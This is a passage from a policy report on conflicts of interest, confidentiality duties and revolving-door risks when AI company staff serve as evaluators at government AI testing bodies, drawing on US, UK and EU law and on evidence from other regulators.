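Suppose the testing centre has 12 evaluators on leave from four AI companies, three from each. When it tests one company's model, that company's three evaluators stand aside and nine remain. Only the three who stand aside know from the inside how the company trains its models. The centre borrowed them largely for that knowledge, but the law stops them from using it where it would help most. They can't advise their colleagues informally either, because advice counts as taking part.

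If the centre helps to write a rule that affects all four companies, all 12 evaluators could be barred from the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* treats rulemaking as a "particular matter of general applicability", so section 208 covers it even though the rule names no company. An evaluator could still work on very broad policy, such as whether the country needs more computer scientists, because such policy doesn't focus on a small group of companies.

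The exemptions for small holdings don't solve the centre's problem. In 2002 the government raised the limit for publicly traded stock from $5,000 to $15,000 (Office of Government Ethics, *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, 2002). An official with less than that can work on a matter even if the company is a party to it. For general matters such as rulemaking, the limit is $50,000 across all the affected companies, with no more than $25,000 in any one of them (Federal Register, 2002). At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $15,000 was worth about 180 shares and $25,000 about 300. The Anthropic researcher in the earlier example had 86,000 shares vesting each year. Before the listing, no holding would have qualified, because the company's stock wasn't publicly traded.

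The exemption for small shareholdings wouldn't help these 12 people, because they also have to stand aside while their companies still employ them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), someone on leave from a university can work on general matters that affect it, provided those matters don't single it out. Company staff on leave don't get the same exemption.

The centre can therefore protect itself by recruiting more widely. The table shows how many evaluators could still work on each matter in the team above, and in a team with two people from each company and four people from universities who have no financial ties to an AI company.

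| Matter | 12 from companies | 8 from companies, 4 from universities |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one company's model | 9 | 10 |
| Dispute between two of the companies | 6 | 8 |
| Rule affecting all four companies | 0 | 4 |

Four people may be enough to help write a rule, but the centre would lose a third of its company experience during the rest of the year. It could instead keep all 12 company evaluators for testing and have permanent staff write the rules. That works only if the permanent staff understand the tests well enough to write the rules without the evaluators' help.

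These numbers assume that an evaluator can test a rival's model, which isn't certain. If company A's main competitor has to delay a release, A may win some of the competitor's customers. That gain usually depends on what the customers decide, so it is probably too indirect to count. But if A and B are the only bidders for a large government contract, and B's bid depends on passing the test, the effect on A is fairly direct, and A's three evaluators should stand aside as well as B's.

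### The government's case and the watchdogs' case

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), argues for letting shares vest. Kupor notes that the federal government employs less than 2% of American workers. Nearly anyone it would want to borrow from the other 98% has substantial deferred pay. Kupor considers making them forfeit it "unworkable" and restructuring it complicated. The London example supports the point about forfeiture, since keeping her equity cut the researcher's loss by more than half.

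Kupor also thinks the government focuses too much on risk and too little on what it could gain from people with different experience. In an interview for *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kupor accepted "some modicum of risk" as long as OPM could contain it. For instance, OPM would not let someone from industry make purchasing decisions.

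Critics questioned the arrangement in interviews with Nextgov/FCW. Michael Fallings, a federal employment lawyer, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. She argued that if the government wants particular people, they should leave their jobs and come to work for it.

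Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thinks the danger lies in section 208, which the Justice Department's opinion mostly assumes won't be a problem. Painter said that someone who owns AI stock and advises the government on AI would have been a "no-go" in that administration, and that an ethics lawyer would have to watch each such person constantly.

The government has the better argument for most of Tech Force's work, because an engineer from an AI company can repair a benefits website for two years without affecting the company's finances much, and a ban on purchasing decisions removes the most obvious temptation. The critics are more persuasive about AI oversight, where an evaluator's ordinary work raises the conflicts that Painter worries about and a purchasing ban does nothing to prevent a biased test.

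CREW has also filed a complaint about Kupor. CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* asks OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a share-trading company and one of Tech Force's partners. Kupor's June 2026 filings report sales of Robinhood stock worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. CREW wants to know what part Kupor played in choosing the partners, and which safeguards apply when Tech Force recruits return to industry. The complaint is only an allegation, and owning or selling the shares isn't illegal in itself. CREW drew on public filings that officials at Kupor's level must make, which shows that disclosure can reveal possible conflicts. But the filings appeared six months after Tech Force's launch, too late to influence the choice of partners.

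### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

Detachment 201 is a US Army Reserve unit that gives technology executives the rank of lieutenant colonel and has them advise senior military officials on AI and modernisation. The Army commissioned four executives in June 2025 and three more a year later. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that these seven members' companies held billions of dollars in defence contracts.

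Stan lists three of them as current chief technology officers: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Dane Knecht of Cloudflare. Under section 208, their companies' financial interests count as their own while they hold those jobs, whatever shares they own. Sam Pullara is a managing director at Sutter Hill Ventures, which invests in start-ups, so working out which matters affect Pullara's interests could take a lawyer some time. Kevin Weil used to be OpenAI's chief product officer, and Serkan Piantino used to work at Reddit. Unless they kept shares or plan to return, their only tie to those companies is past employment. Bob McGrew advises Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and how the law treats that role would depend on its terms.

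Section 209 probably matters little here, because reservists often count as special government employees and the statute also lets employers keep paying reservists on certain kinds of active duty. The main legal limit is section 208, which applies only to particular matters. Sankar can advise the Army on how to train officers to use software, but not on a contract for which Palantir is bidding. Advice to buy more of a type of software that only Palantir and one or two rivals sell falls between these cases. An ethics lawyer might allow it because there is no contract yet, though it could be worth more to Palantir than any single contract.

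The unit also shows that rank is a poor guide to influence. A lieutenant colonel is roughly equivalent to a GS-14 civilian, the grade that reassured the Justice Department about Tech Force. But one who runs technology at a major defence contractor and talks directly to senior officials has much more influence than the rank suggests. An oversight body should look at whom an expert advises and about what.

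### Fellows whom foundations pay

Charitable foundations pay for some AI specialists to work in government, through programmes such as the Horizon Fellowship. These fellows usually own no AI company shares and have no company job to return to, so they avoid most of the problems above. But a foundation can have strong views on how the government should regulate AI.

Section 209 has no general exception for charities. If a foundation adds $50,000 to a federal employee's salary because she does useful work on AI, both commit a crime. The foundation can pay an expert who serves without government pay, or a special government employee. It can also give the money to a university or nonprofit that lends the fellow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. These two statutes cover the executive branch, so a fellow in a congressional office comes under Congress's own rules.

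Section 208 doesn't cover the usual worry about these fellows, which is that they want a stricter or looser law, because that is not a financial interest. It might not apply even if the foundation's main donor owned a large stake in an AI company. The donor isn't the fellow's employer, so the donor's shares wouldn't normally count as the fellow's interest. They would count if the fellow were negotiating for a job with the donor. Many fellows presumably hope for another grant or a job at a group with the same funder, but Section 208 doesn't treat that hope as an arrangement.

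One foundation paying for many of an office's specialists is a bigger risk than any single fellow's views, because most of the expert advice then comes from people the foundation selected. A fellow who believes in stricter rules might have believed in them without the fellowship, and many permanent officials have strong views too. Recusing fellows from particular cases wouldn't reduce the foundation's influence, because they have no particular company to avoid. An oversight body could name its fellows' funders and limit how many fellows each one supports.

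### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the AI testing centre, but then chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department changed its mind during onboarding, and a correction to the article removed an earlier statement that Burns would be leaving the centre. Hansen, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign as director. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that Burns lasted four days. These accounts may describe the same few days, since new officials often start work before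 finishing their paperwork.

The Commerce Department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Hansen relays the Post's explanation that the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal fight with the administration because it wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

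The reported objection was to Burns's past job itself, but shares in Anthropic could have created a real conflict of interest. Burns had been at the company since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile that Hansen consulted, and may well have owned some. They could have been hard to sell because Anthropic was unlisted. A director who kept them would have had to stand aside from tests of Anthropic's models in the same month that the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that most worried governments at the time. Still, either selling the shares or standing aside would have dealt with the conflict.

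In March the government decided that people could work for Tech Force while OpenAI or xAI still employed them and their shares kept vesting, but in April it reportedly rejected Burns for having worked at Anthropic. A director has far more power than a Tech Force manager, so a stricter standard would be reasonable, but if the concern had been conflicts of interest, the government would have asked about shares and future jobs. If the Post's account is right, Burns lost the job because of a political dispute.

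Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In a letter from the House of Representatives, Khanna (2026) asked the department about reports that the White House had ousted both directors. Anthropic staff considering government service could reasonably conclude that selling their shares and giving up their right to return might not be enough.

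### What the remedies cost in recruits

No study seems to have measured how many recruits each remedy deters, so the best available guide is what each one would require an expert to give up.

Selling shares removes the financial interest, and it is the right remedy for someone who has resigned and whose shares have all vested. Ian Hogarth sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining the British institute. An American official who must sell to avoid a conflict can get a certificate of divestiture, which lets her defer capital gains tax if she reinvests in approved assets such as diversified funds, but special government employees aren't eligible.

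A researcher who sells her stock gives up any later rise in its price. If she had sold $1 million of Anthropic stock at the listing price, she would have missed a gain of about $450,000 by 4 December. The limits on staff sales after the listing might also have prevented her from selling that much.

She can't sell unvested shares, so if the testing centre banned AI stock outright, she would have to forfeit them, giving up $14 million in the earlier example. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, one bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, already forbids some of its staff to own shares in commercial banks. Few people who apply to be bank examiners have millions of dollars in unvested bank stock, so the ban deters few applicants. A similar ban at an AI testing centre would exclude many of the people with the most recent inside knowledge.

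The company could instead speed up vesting so that she owns all her shares before she resigns and can then sell them. The Office of Legal Counsel once approved a similar arrangement for a federal employee because the company had done the same for people with other legal needs, such as dividing property in a divorce. This would end nearly all her ties to the company, and she would lose little. The company might well refuse, though, because it would lose its financial hold on her. Doing this only for people going into government could also violate section 209.

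In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's investments without telling her what the trust owns. But she knows what she put in, so section 208 still applies to her original shares until the trustee has sold nearly all of them. Unvested shares can't go into the trust, because she isn't yet free to transfer them. Blind trusts suit rich people with many different investments, but an engineer whose wealth is mostly in one company would do better to sell the shares and avoid the trust's legal fees.

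Recusal requires recruits to give up the least. The engineer keeps her shares, her leave and her promised job. Most of the burden falls on the oversight body, which in the example above lost a quarter of its team for each company's test and the whole team for a general rule. Recusal may still deter people who want to join to make their own company's models safer. An oversight body that relies on it should tell applicants which work they won't be able to do, and should keep enough people without company ties to do that work.

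Senior federal officials must publish their holdings, but a GS-14 evaluator usually reports hers privately to her agency, if at all, so outsiders can't check whether she should have recused herself. Public disclosure costs no money, but publishing exact holdings would probably put off some newly rich staff at AI companies, who would object to strangers knowing how rich they are. A test report could instead list the home employer of everyone who worked on it and state whether each person has shares or a promised job there, without giving amounts. Readers would have most of what they need to judge the report, and fewer engineers would refuse to serve.

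## What rotating experts promise to keep secret

An evaluator who recuses herself from testing her own company's models spends most of her time on its rivals' models. This protects the tests from bias, but it also means she sees the secrets her company would most like to know.

In May 2026 the US AI testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none at all, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. An engineer on leave from one of these five companies could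 spend a year testing the other four's unreleased models and then go back to her old job.

### Five kinds of promise

People tend to call all of an expert's commitments "pledges", but she may be under five different ones, and breaking them has different consequences.

- A statutory duty of secrecy comes with the post, whether or not she signs anything. Breaking it may be a crime.
- A confidentiality undertaking is a document that she signs for the host body. It can cover information that no statute protects, and it makes it hard for her to say later that she didn't know the rules.
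- A contract with a company may be her own, such as the confidentiality terms in her employment contract. It may also be the host body's agreement with a company whose model it tests. She isn't a party to that agreement, so the company would normally have to take a breach up with the host body.
- A security clearance is permission to see classified information. In the United States she also signs an agreement to protect that information, but most company secrets aren't classified.
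- An ethics pledge limits the jobs she may take afterwards or the officials she may contact. She could keep such a pledge perfectly and still tell her new colleagues everything she knows on her first day.

### The terms that nobody outside can read

No AI oversight body appears to have published the confidentiality undertaking that its evaluators sign. The agreements with companies are mostly secret too. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that when the American centre made its first two agreements in August 2024, its parent agency withheld them because of "commercial sensitivities". In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British government has published memoranda of understanding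 with some AI companies, but these describe general aims and do not specify what a tester may see or repeat.

The closest thing to public terms is one clause of the June 2026 presidential order on early testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under that clause, the government's access to a model comes with requirements to keep information confidential, guard it against hackers and disloyal insiders, protect the company's intellectual property, and limit how the information is used. The limit on use is important because a ban on disclosure alone would let an expert apply what she had learned.

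The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which the White House finished in August and had still not released a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The order classifies the government's method of measuring models' hacking abilities, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the government needn't broadcast something merely because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only companies that might take part would see the details, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

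*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the secrecy. The nonprofit Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An engineer considering joining the testing centre therefore can't read the rules she would work under, although her company may have helped write them.

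One American secrecy agreement, Standard Form 312, is public. Everyone who gets access to classified information signs it, promising to "never divulge classified information" without authority. The promise has no end date. It would cover the classified hacking tests, but not an ordinary trade secret that a company shared with the centre.

### Company secrets learned in office

The main American law on such secrets is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18. It forbids federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, what they learn at work about a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" (text published by NASA). Offenders must lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both (PolicyRisk's *Disclosure of Confidential Information Generally*). An engineer on a term appointment is a federal employee, so the act covers her from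 her first day.

The act less clearly covers her after she leaves, when the temptation is greatest. It begins "Whoever, being an officer or employee of the United States", which could refer only to someone who still holds the job (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*). A later phrase about company staff who come to an agency under one particular exchange law includes anyone who "is or was" on such an assignment. A defence lawyer could argue that Congress knew how to include former staff and chose not to for ordinary employees. That argument could decide a case, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee (U.S. Department of Justice, *Protection Of Government Property*).

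The act also bans only disclosure. If the engineer returns to her company and designs a better safety filter because she has seen a rival's, she has used the rival's secret but may never have told anyone about it. The rival could sue her company under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which covers use as well as disclosure. But the rival would first have to find out, and then prove that she hadn't thought of the design herself.

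Prosecutions under section 1905 are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from a project that collects federal enforcement data, lists two in the 2026 fiscal year. This count doesn't show whether officials seldom leak company secrets or seldom get caught.

British law is almost the reverse. The Official Secrets Act 1989 clearly covers former officials, whether or not they have "signed the Act". But it protects only certain kinds of information, chiefly about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. It would not normally cover a company's training method, but it might cover a working technique for getting hacking instructions out of a model, because it protects information whose release would be likely to lead to an offence. The maximum sentence is two years.

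For everything else, the AI Security Institute relies on the terms under which civil servants work. The Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. This covers both trade secrets and test questions. But breaking the rule isn't a crime in itself, and an employer can't dismiss someone who has already left, so the government would have to sue.

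The EU's rule is the broadest. Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the law, including outside experts and contractors. It protects trade secrets, source code, and the conduct of inspections, investigations and audits (activeMind.legal, *Article 78*). EU staff rules add a duty of secrecy that continues after an official leaves. Article 78 makes an exception where EU law allows someone to reveal a trade secret, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Its last paragraph lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it (*Article 78*), so a company's secrets may reach experts in other countries.

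### What weapons inspectors and census staff promise

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long faced the same problem, because its inspectors visit commercial nuclear plants whose owners compete with one another. Its statute forbids staff to disclose any industrial secret they learn through their duties. Many countries have also signed an additional agreement that requires the agency to protect commercial secrets through its conditions of employment and to have a procedure for suspected breaches.

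The Chemical Weapons Convention is more detailed, perhaps because its inspectors enter ordinary chemical factories. Its annex on confidentiality requires each job description to state what confidential information the post needs. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, while a general duty not to disclose has no time limit. After a serious breach, the head of the organisation can waive the person's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case.

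An AI oversight body could copy nearly all of this. The ban on incidental records would be especially useful because an evaluator who talks to a company's engineers for three months will hear a lot that is unrelated to the test.

The US Census Bureau's rules could be a model for closing the gap in the Trade Secrets Act. Its staff swear an oath to protect people's answers, and the criminal penalty of up to five years in prison applies to anyone "being or having been" an employee. Outside researchers can take the same oath and work with the data for a limited time, in secure rooms or on secure systems. Bureau staff check the results before the researchers take them away. This arrangement is very close to rotation, and Congress could extend the same rules to AI evaluators with a short amendment.

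| Rule | What it protects | Does it bind people who have left? | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Company secrets | Unclear for most | One year in prison |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Mainly security, defence, foreign relations and crime | Yes | Two years in prison |
| UK Civil Service Code | Official information in general | Yes | Dismissal, or a civil claim |
| EU AI Act and staff rules | Company secrets, inspections and audits | Yes | Usually disciplinary |
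| Chemical Weapons Convention | Confidential information from inspections | Yes | Prosecution, if immunity is waived |
| US census law | People's and firms' answers | Yes | Five years in prison |

The comparison with the census is limited because an AI evaluator's most valuable information may be a single idea that she can remember after she leaves. A researcher who has used census data remembers a few statistical findings, but the individual answers stay in the building.

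### What she still owes her company

Almost every AI company makes its engineers agree to keep its methods secret, and the agreement still applies while they are on leave and after they resign. An oversight body may therefore borrow an engineer for her inside knowledge and then find that she isn't allowed to share it.

She can still share her general expertise, because trade secrets law usually lets people take their ordinary professional experience with them. She can tell her colleagues which kinds of test tend to mislead or which documents a training team is likely to keep, but not the exact recipe for her company's latest model. The boundary is vague, and a cautious engineer will probably say less than the law allows. A secondment agreement could help by listing subjects the company will let her discuss.

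The EU AI Office can demand such details from the company itself, and the engineer can help write the request without revealing secrets.

Some companies have also asked departing staff not to criticise them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it. An evaluator bound by such a clause could hardly sign a critical report on her former employer. An oversight body should therefore ask recruits what agreements they have signed before giving them work.

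Non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, matter less for the move into government, because an oversight body isn't a competitor. California doesn't enforce them. British courts do if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used periods of up to a year for some British staff. If a researcher resigns with a one-year clause and serves two years at the AI Security Institute, the clause will have expired when she leaves, and she can go straight to a competitor, knowing both her old company's secrets and those she learned at the institute. If she is on secondment instead, the year won't have started, because she still works for the company.

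### When she may speak anyway

Secrecy agreements have exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Companies are supposed to mention this exception in their confidentiality agreements. If a company leaves it out, it loses the right to some kinds of damages from the employee who signed the agreement.

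The exception is narrow. If the engineer knows that her company told California it had run a safety test that it never ran, she can report it. But the exception doesn't protect her if she merely thinks that a lawful training method is dangerous, or that knowing about it would help her colleagues design a better test.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, goes further. It bars their developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger needn't involve a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher on leave would have a good claim to it, while an engineer who had worked only on making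 training faster might not.

An expert may also want to report her host body, for example because it has hidden an alarming test result. Under American law, a federal agency can't enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless the agreement states that it leaves whistleblowers' rights intact. Federal employees can take their concerns, including classified ones, to an inspector general, but giving classified results to a newspaper would still be a crime. In Britain, whistleblowing law doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself an offence, and the Official Secrets Act has no general public interest defence.

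### From testing company A to working for company B

Suppose the engineer spends three months testing company A's unreleased model for the US AI testing centre. Six months later she joins company B, A's closest rival. She takes no documents and intends to keep her promises. The table lists six things she might know.

| What she knows | How long it helps B | Could she keep it from affecting her work? |
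|---|---|---|
| A's planned release date | Until the release | Yes, by saying nothing |
| A's test scores | Until A or the centre publishes them | Yes |
| An attack that defeats A's safeguards | Until A fixes the weakness | Only partly |
| The centre's private tests | Until the centre replaces them | Only partly |
| A's better way of filtering dangerous answers | Perhaps years | Hardly |
| A research idea that A tried and dropped | Perhaps years | No |

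The hardest case is an idea that A tried and dropped. Suppose her team at B proposes to spend six months on it. Arguing against the plan would give B the benefit of A's failure, but keeping quiet would let her colleagues waste those months. She could leave the room, but colleagues who know her previous job might guess why. Nobody can unlearn a method, so keeping a promise not to use it means making decisions as though she knew less than she does.

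The attack raises a different problem. If B's safeguards have the same weakness, the public would be better off if she fixed it, and she shouldn't have to choose between that and her promise. The testing centre could ask A's permission to warn other companies, leaving out anything that identifies A's design. The presidential order already sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and industry share information about ordinary software flaws and fix them. A similar one for weaknesses in safeguards would spare departing experts this choice.

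Her legal obligations are uneven. If the hacking results are classified, she must never reveal them to anyone without authority. A's filter is a trade secret, so A could sue if she used it. The Trade Secrets Act may or may not still apply to her. Even if it does, it protects information about companies, so it may not cover the centre's own test questions or its plans for which company to examine next. In a European body, Article 78 would protect both, because leaking them would undermine inspections and audits. An American body would have to rely on classification or on its own undertaking.

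Company A probably couldn't stop her from taking the job. In 1995 an American appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a new job at a rival for about five months, because he could hardly have avoided relying on PepsiCo's plans. But California's courts have rejected that reasoning, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let a judge block someone from a job merely because of what she knows.

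### How anyone would find out

A host body can help prevent or detect the copying of files by logging who opened which document, keeping sensitive material on its own machines and looking for unusual downloads. These measures do not detect a conversation about the material at B's office a year later, and A would probably not hear of one unless somebody at B reported it.

Leaked test questions are easier to detect, at least when the leak is large. The centre could randomly split its private questions in half, show evaluators one half and seal the other. If B's next model does much better on the half that the engineer saw, those questions have probably leaked.

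Say each half has 200 questions, and B's model gets 80% right on the familiar half and 60% on the sealed half. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 4.5 percentage points, so this 20-point gap is very strong evidence, but a 5-point gap would mean almost nothing. To detect a 5-point gap reliably enough to justify an inquiry, the centre would need roughly 750 questions in each half, and good questions in specialised fields such as hacking are expensive to write.

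Even a large gap wouldn't identify the culprit. Another evaluator could have leaked the questions, or the company might have recorded them when the centre ran the test on company servers. The method would also miss a subtler leak. If the engineer tells B only that the centre cares a lot about a certain type of attack, B can train against that type, and scores on both halves will rise together.

### Limiting what each expert learns

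A host body can do little about a secret once an expert knows it, so the most reliable protection is to show her fewer secrets. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, are a good model. Authorities may see a system's source code only if they need it to check that the system complies, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient (*Article 74*). An AI testing centre could similarly show experts an unreleased model's answers first, then its documentation, and its inner workings only if a specific question remains.

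If an evaluator has to justify each request, some tests will miss things. She may not find a problem that nobody suspected, and finding such problems is part of what the centre hired her to do.

Assigning a separate team to each model reduces exposure with fewer drawbacks. In the earlier example of 12 evaluators, three from each of four companies, nine people from rival companies learn about each model if everyone without a conflict works on every test. Across four models, that makes 36 cases of an evaluator learning a rival's secrets. With a team of three for each model, there are 12. The centre also knows whom to ask if something leaks. But a team of three is small, and the best person for a task may be on another team.

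The centre could give the deepest access to staff with no company to return to, such as permanent employees and academics. Experts from industry would then help to design tests and interpret results that don't reveal a company's methods. This looks like the best arrangement for the most sensitive material, provided the centre has enough permanent staff who can handle it. The arrangement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because academics may take jobs at AI companies later.

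The last option is to delay her return, or at least to keep her away from competing work for a while. At Tarassenko's rate of three model generations a year, a six-month delay makes her knowledge one or two generations old. Release dates, scores and known weaknesses will mostly have lost their value by then, though a good method may still be valuable.

A six-month delay would also cost £55,000 in pay for the London researcher at her institute salary, or £157,500 at her company salary. An expert who had to bear that cost herself might not come at all. LawAI warns that restrictions after service could interfere with people's work long after a brief stint has ended. If B pays her to work on something unrelated during the delay, she keeps earning a salary, but B has to keep her away from related work that it would profit from her doing. A delay makes sense for someone who has had deep access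 to a direct competitor's model, but is hard to justify for someone who has only seen test scores.

### Secrecy and the American halt in publishing

A public body can also keep too much secret. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told the US AI testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the presidential order. The pause was still in effect in November, according to ABC News.

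The centre has published some of its findings. In July, it and the British institute reported in a joint assessment that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, didn't stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. But *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study that subject and publish the results as appropriate.

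Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A report that explains how to make a model plan an attack would help attackers, and companies might refuse access if the government published their trade secrets. Neither reason applies to a finding that a Chinese model repeats its government's talking points. On the public record, the halt goes well beyond what security requires, though the administration may have unstated reasons.

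In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to the White House, Republican senator Budd (2026) accepts that the National Security Agency should have a large role in assessing models. But he asks that the centre be free to publish as much as possible, because other researchers build on its findings and American businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Other government testers publish a lot. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, according to ABC News. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office also published reports until the Pentagon ended them in August 2026. Congress gave that office responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Outsiders often can't tell whether a testing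 office is honest or competent unless they can read its work.

Publishing test results matters more for a body that borrows its staff from industry. If evaluators from company B test company A's model and the results stay secret, no one outside the government, including A's customers, can judge whether the test was fair. Published findings let other researchers repeat the tests, which is one of the few ways to catch a biased evaluator.

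Publishing also makes rotation safer because an evaluator can't give her next employer an unfair advantage with information that everybody already has. When the centre stops publishing, only its staff know the scores and the general lessons about testing, which makes those staff more valuable to the companies that hire them next. The centre could publish the overall results, the kinds of weakness it found and the limits of its tests soon after a model's release. It could hold back test questions, working attacks and companies' designs for as long as they remain dangerous or commercially sensitive. Departing experts would then have fewer secrets to keep and a clearer idea of what they were.

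## What happens when experts return to industry

The prospect of returning to industry may affect how an expert does her job long before she leaves. Economists have two theories about this effect.

The first theory is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Researchers call this regulatory capture, rent seeking or "quid pro quo", though no deal has to be made. An evaluator who would like to work at a company one day may give it the benefit of the doubt. If this theory is right, officials who later join industry should be more lenient than colleagues who stay, especially towards their future employers.

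The second theory, which researchers call the human capital or "regulatory schooling" theory, is that officials work harder and learn more because companies want to hire people who are good at the job. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a company's model, for example, would show the company how useful she could be to it. If the theory is right, officials who later leave should be at least as tough as those who stay. But the same incentive may lead officials to favour complicated rules that companies need former officials to explain.

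### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

The best evidence for the second theory comes from lawyers at the SEC, the American financial markets regulator. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

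Nearly all such cases settle, so counting wins would be of little use. The researchers instead looked at how much the SEC collected in damages, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than the others. The two groups did about equally well on the other two measures.

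The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose next firm was at the 75th percentile for this work won 28% more in damages than those whose next firm was at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive. The firms with the most to gain from a friendly SEC lawyer therefore hired the tougher ones.

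On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, connections may be worth more than skill.

The study covers only cases the SEC had already filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more quietly by not bringing a case, and the SEC doesn't publish data on those decisions. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point to The New York Times. The group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court.

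Bank regulators show a similar pattern, although the evidence is less direct. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency.

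This is weak evidence about how any individual behaved, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs people who understand the regulator, and it may hire them whether or not they were strict. The CVs are better evidence of how long people stay, and they show that even agencies that never planned to rotate their staff have ended up doing so to some extent. About 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with only 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

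### Patent examiners

The best evidence for the first theory comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, 2018) studied just over a million patent applications, mostly from 2001 to 2015. Many examiners leave after a few years to join the law firms that file applications, so examiners often judge applications from firms they would like to join.

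The patent office assigns applications to the examiners in each specialist group more or less at random, so an examiner can't choose easy cases from a firm she likes. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions about the firm that later hired her with her decisions about other firms, adjusting for how often each firm's applications usually succeed. Examiners were 8.5 percentage points more likely to approve an application from their future employer, and the average approval rate was 63%.

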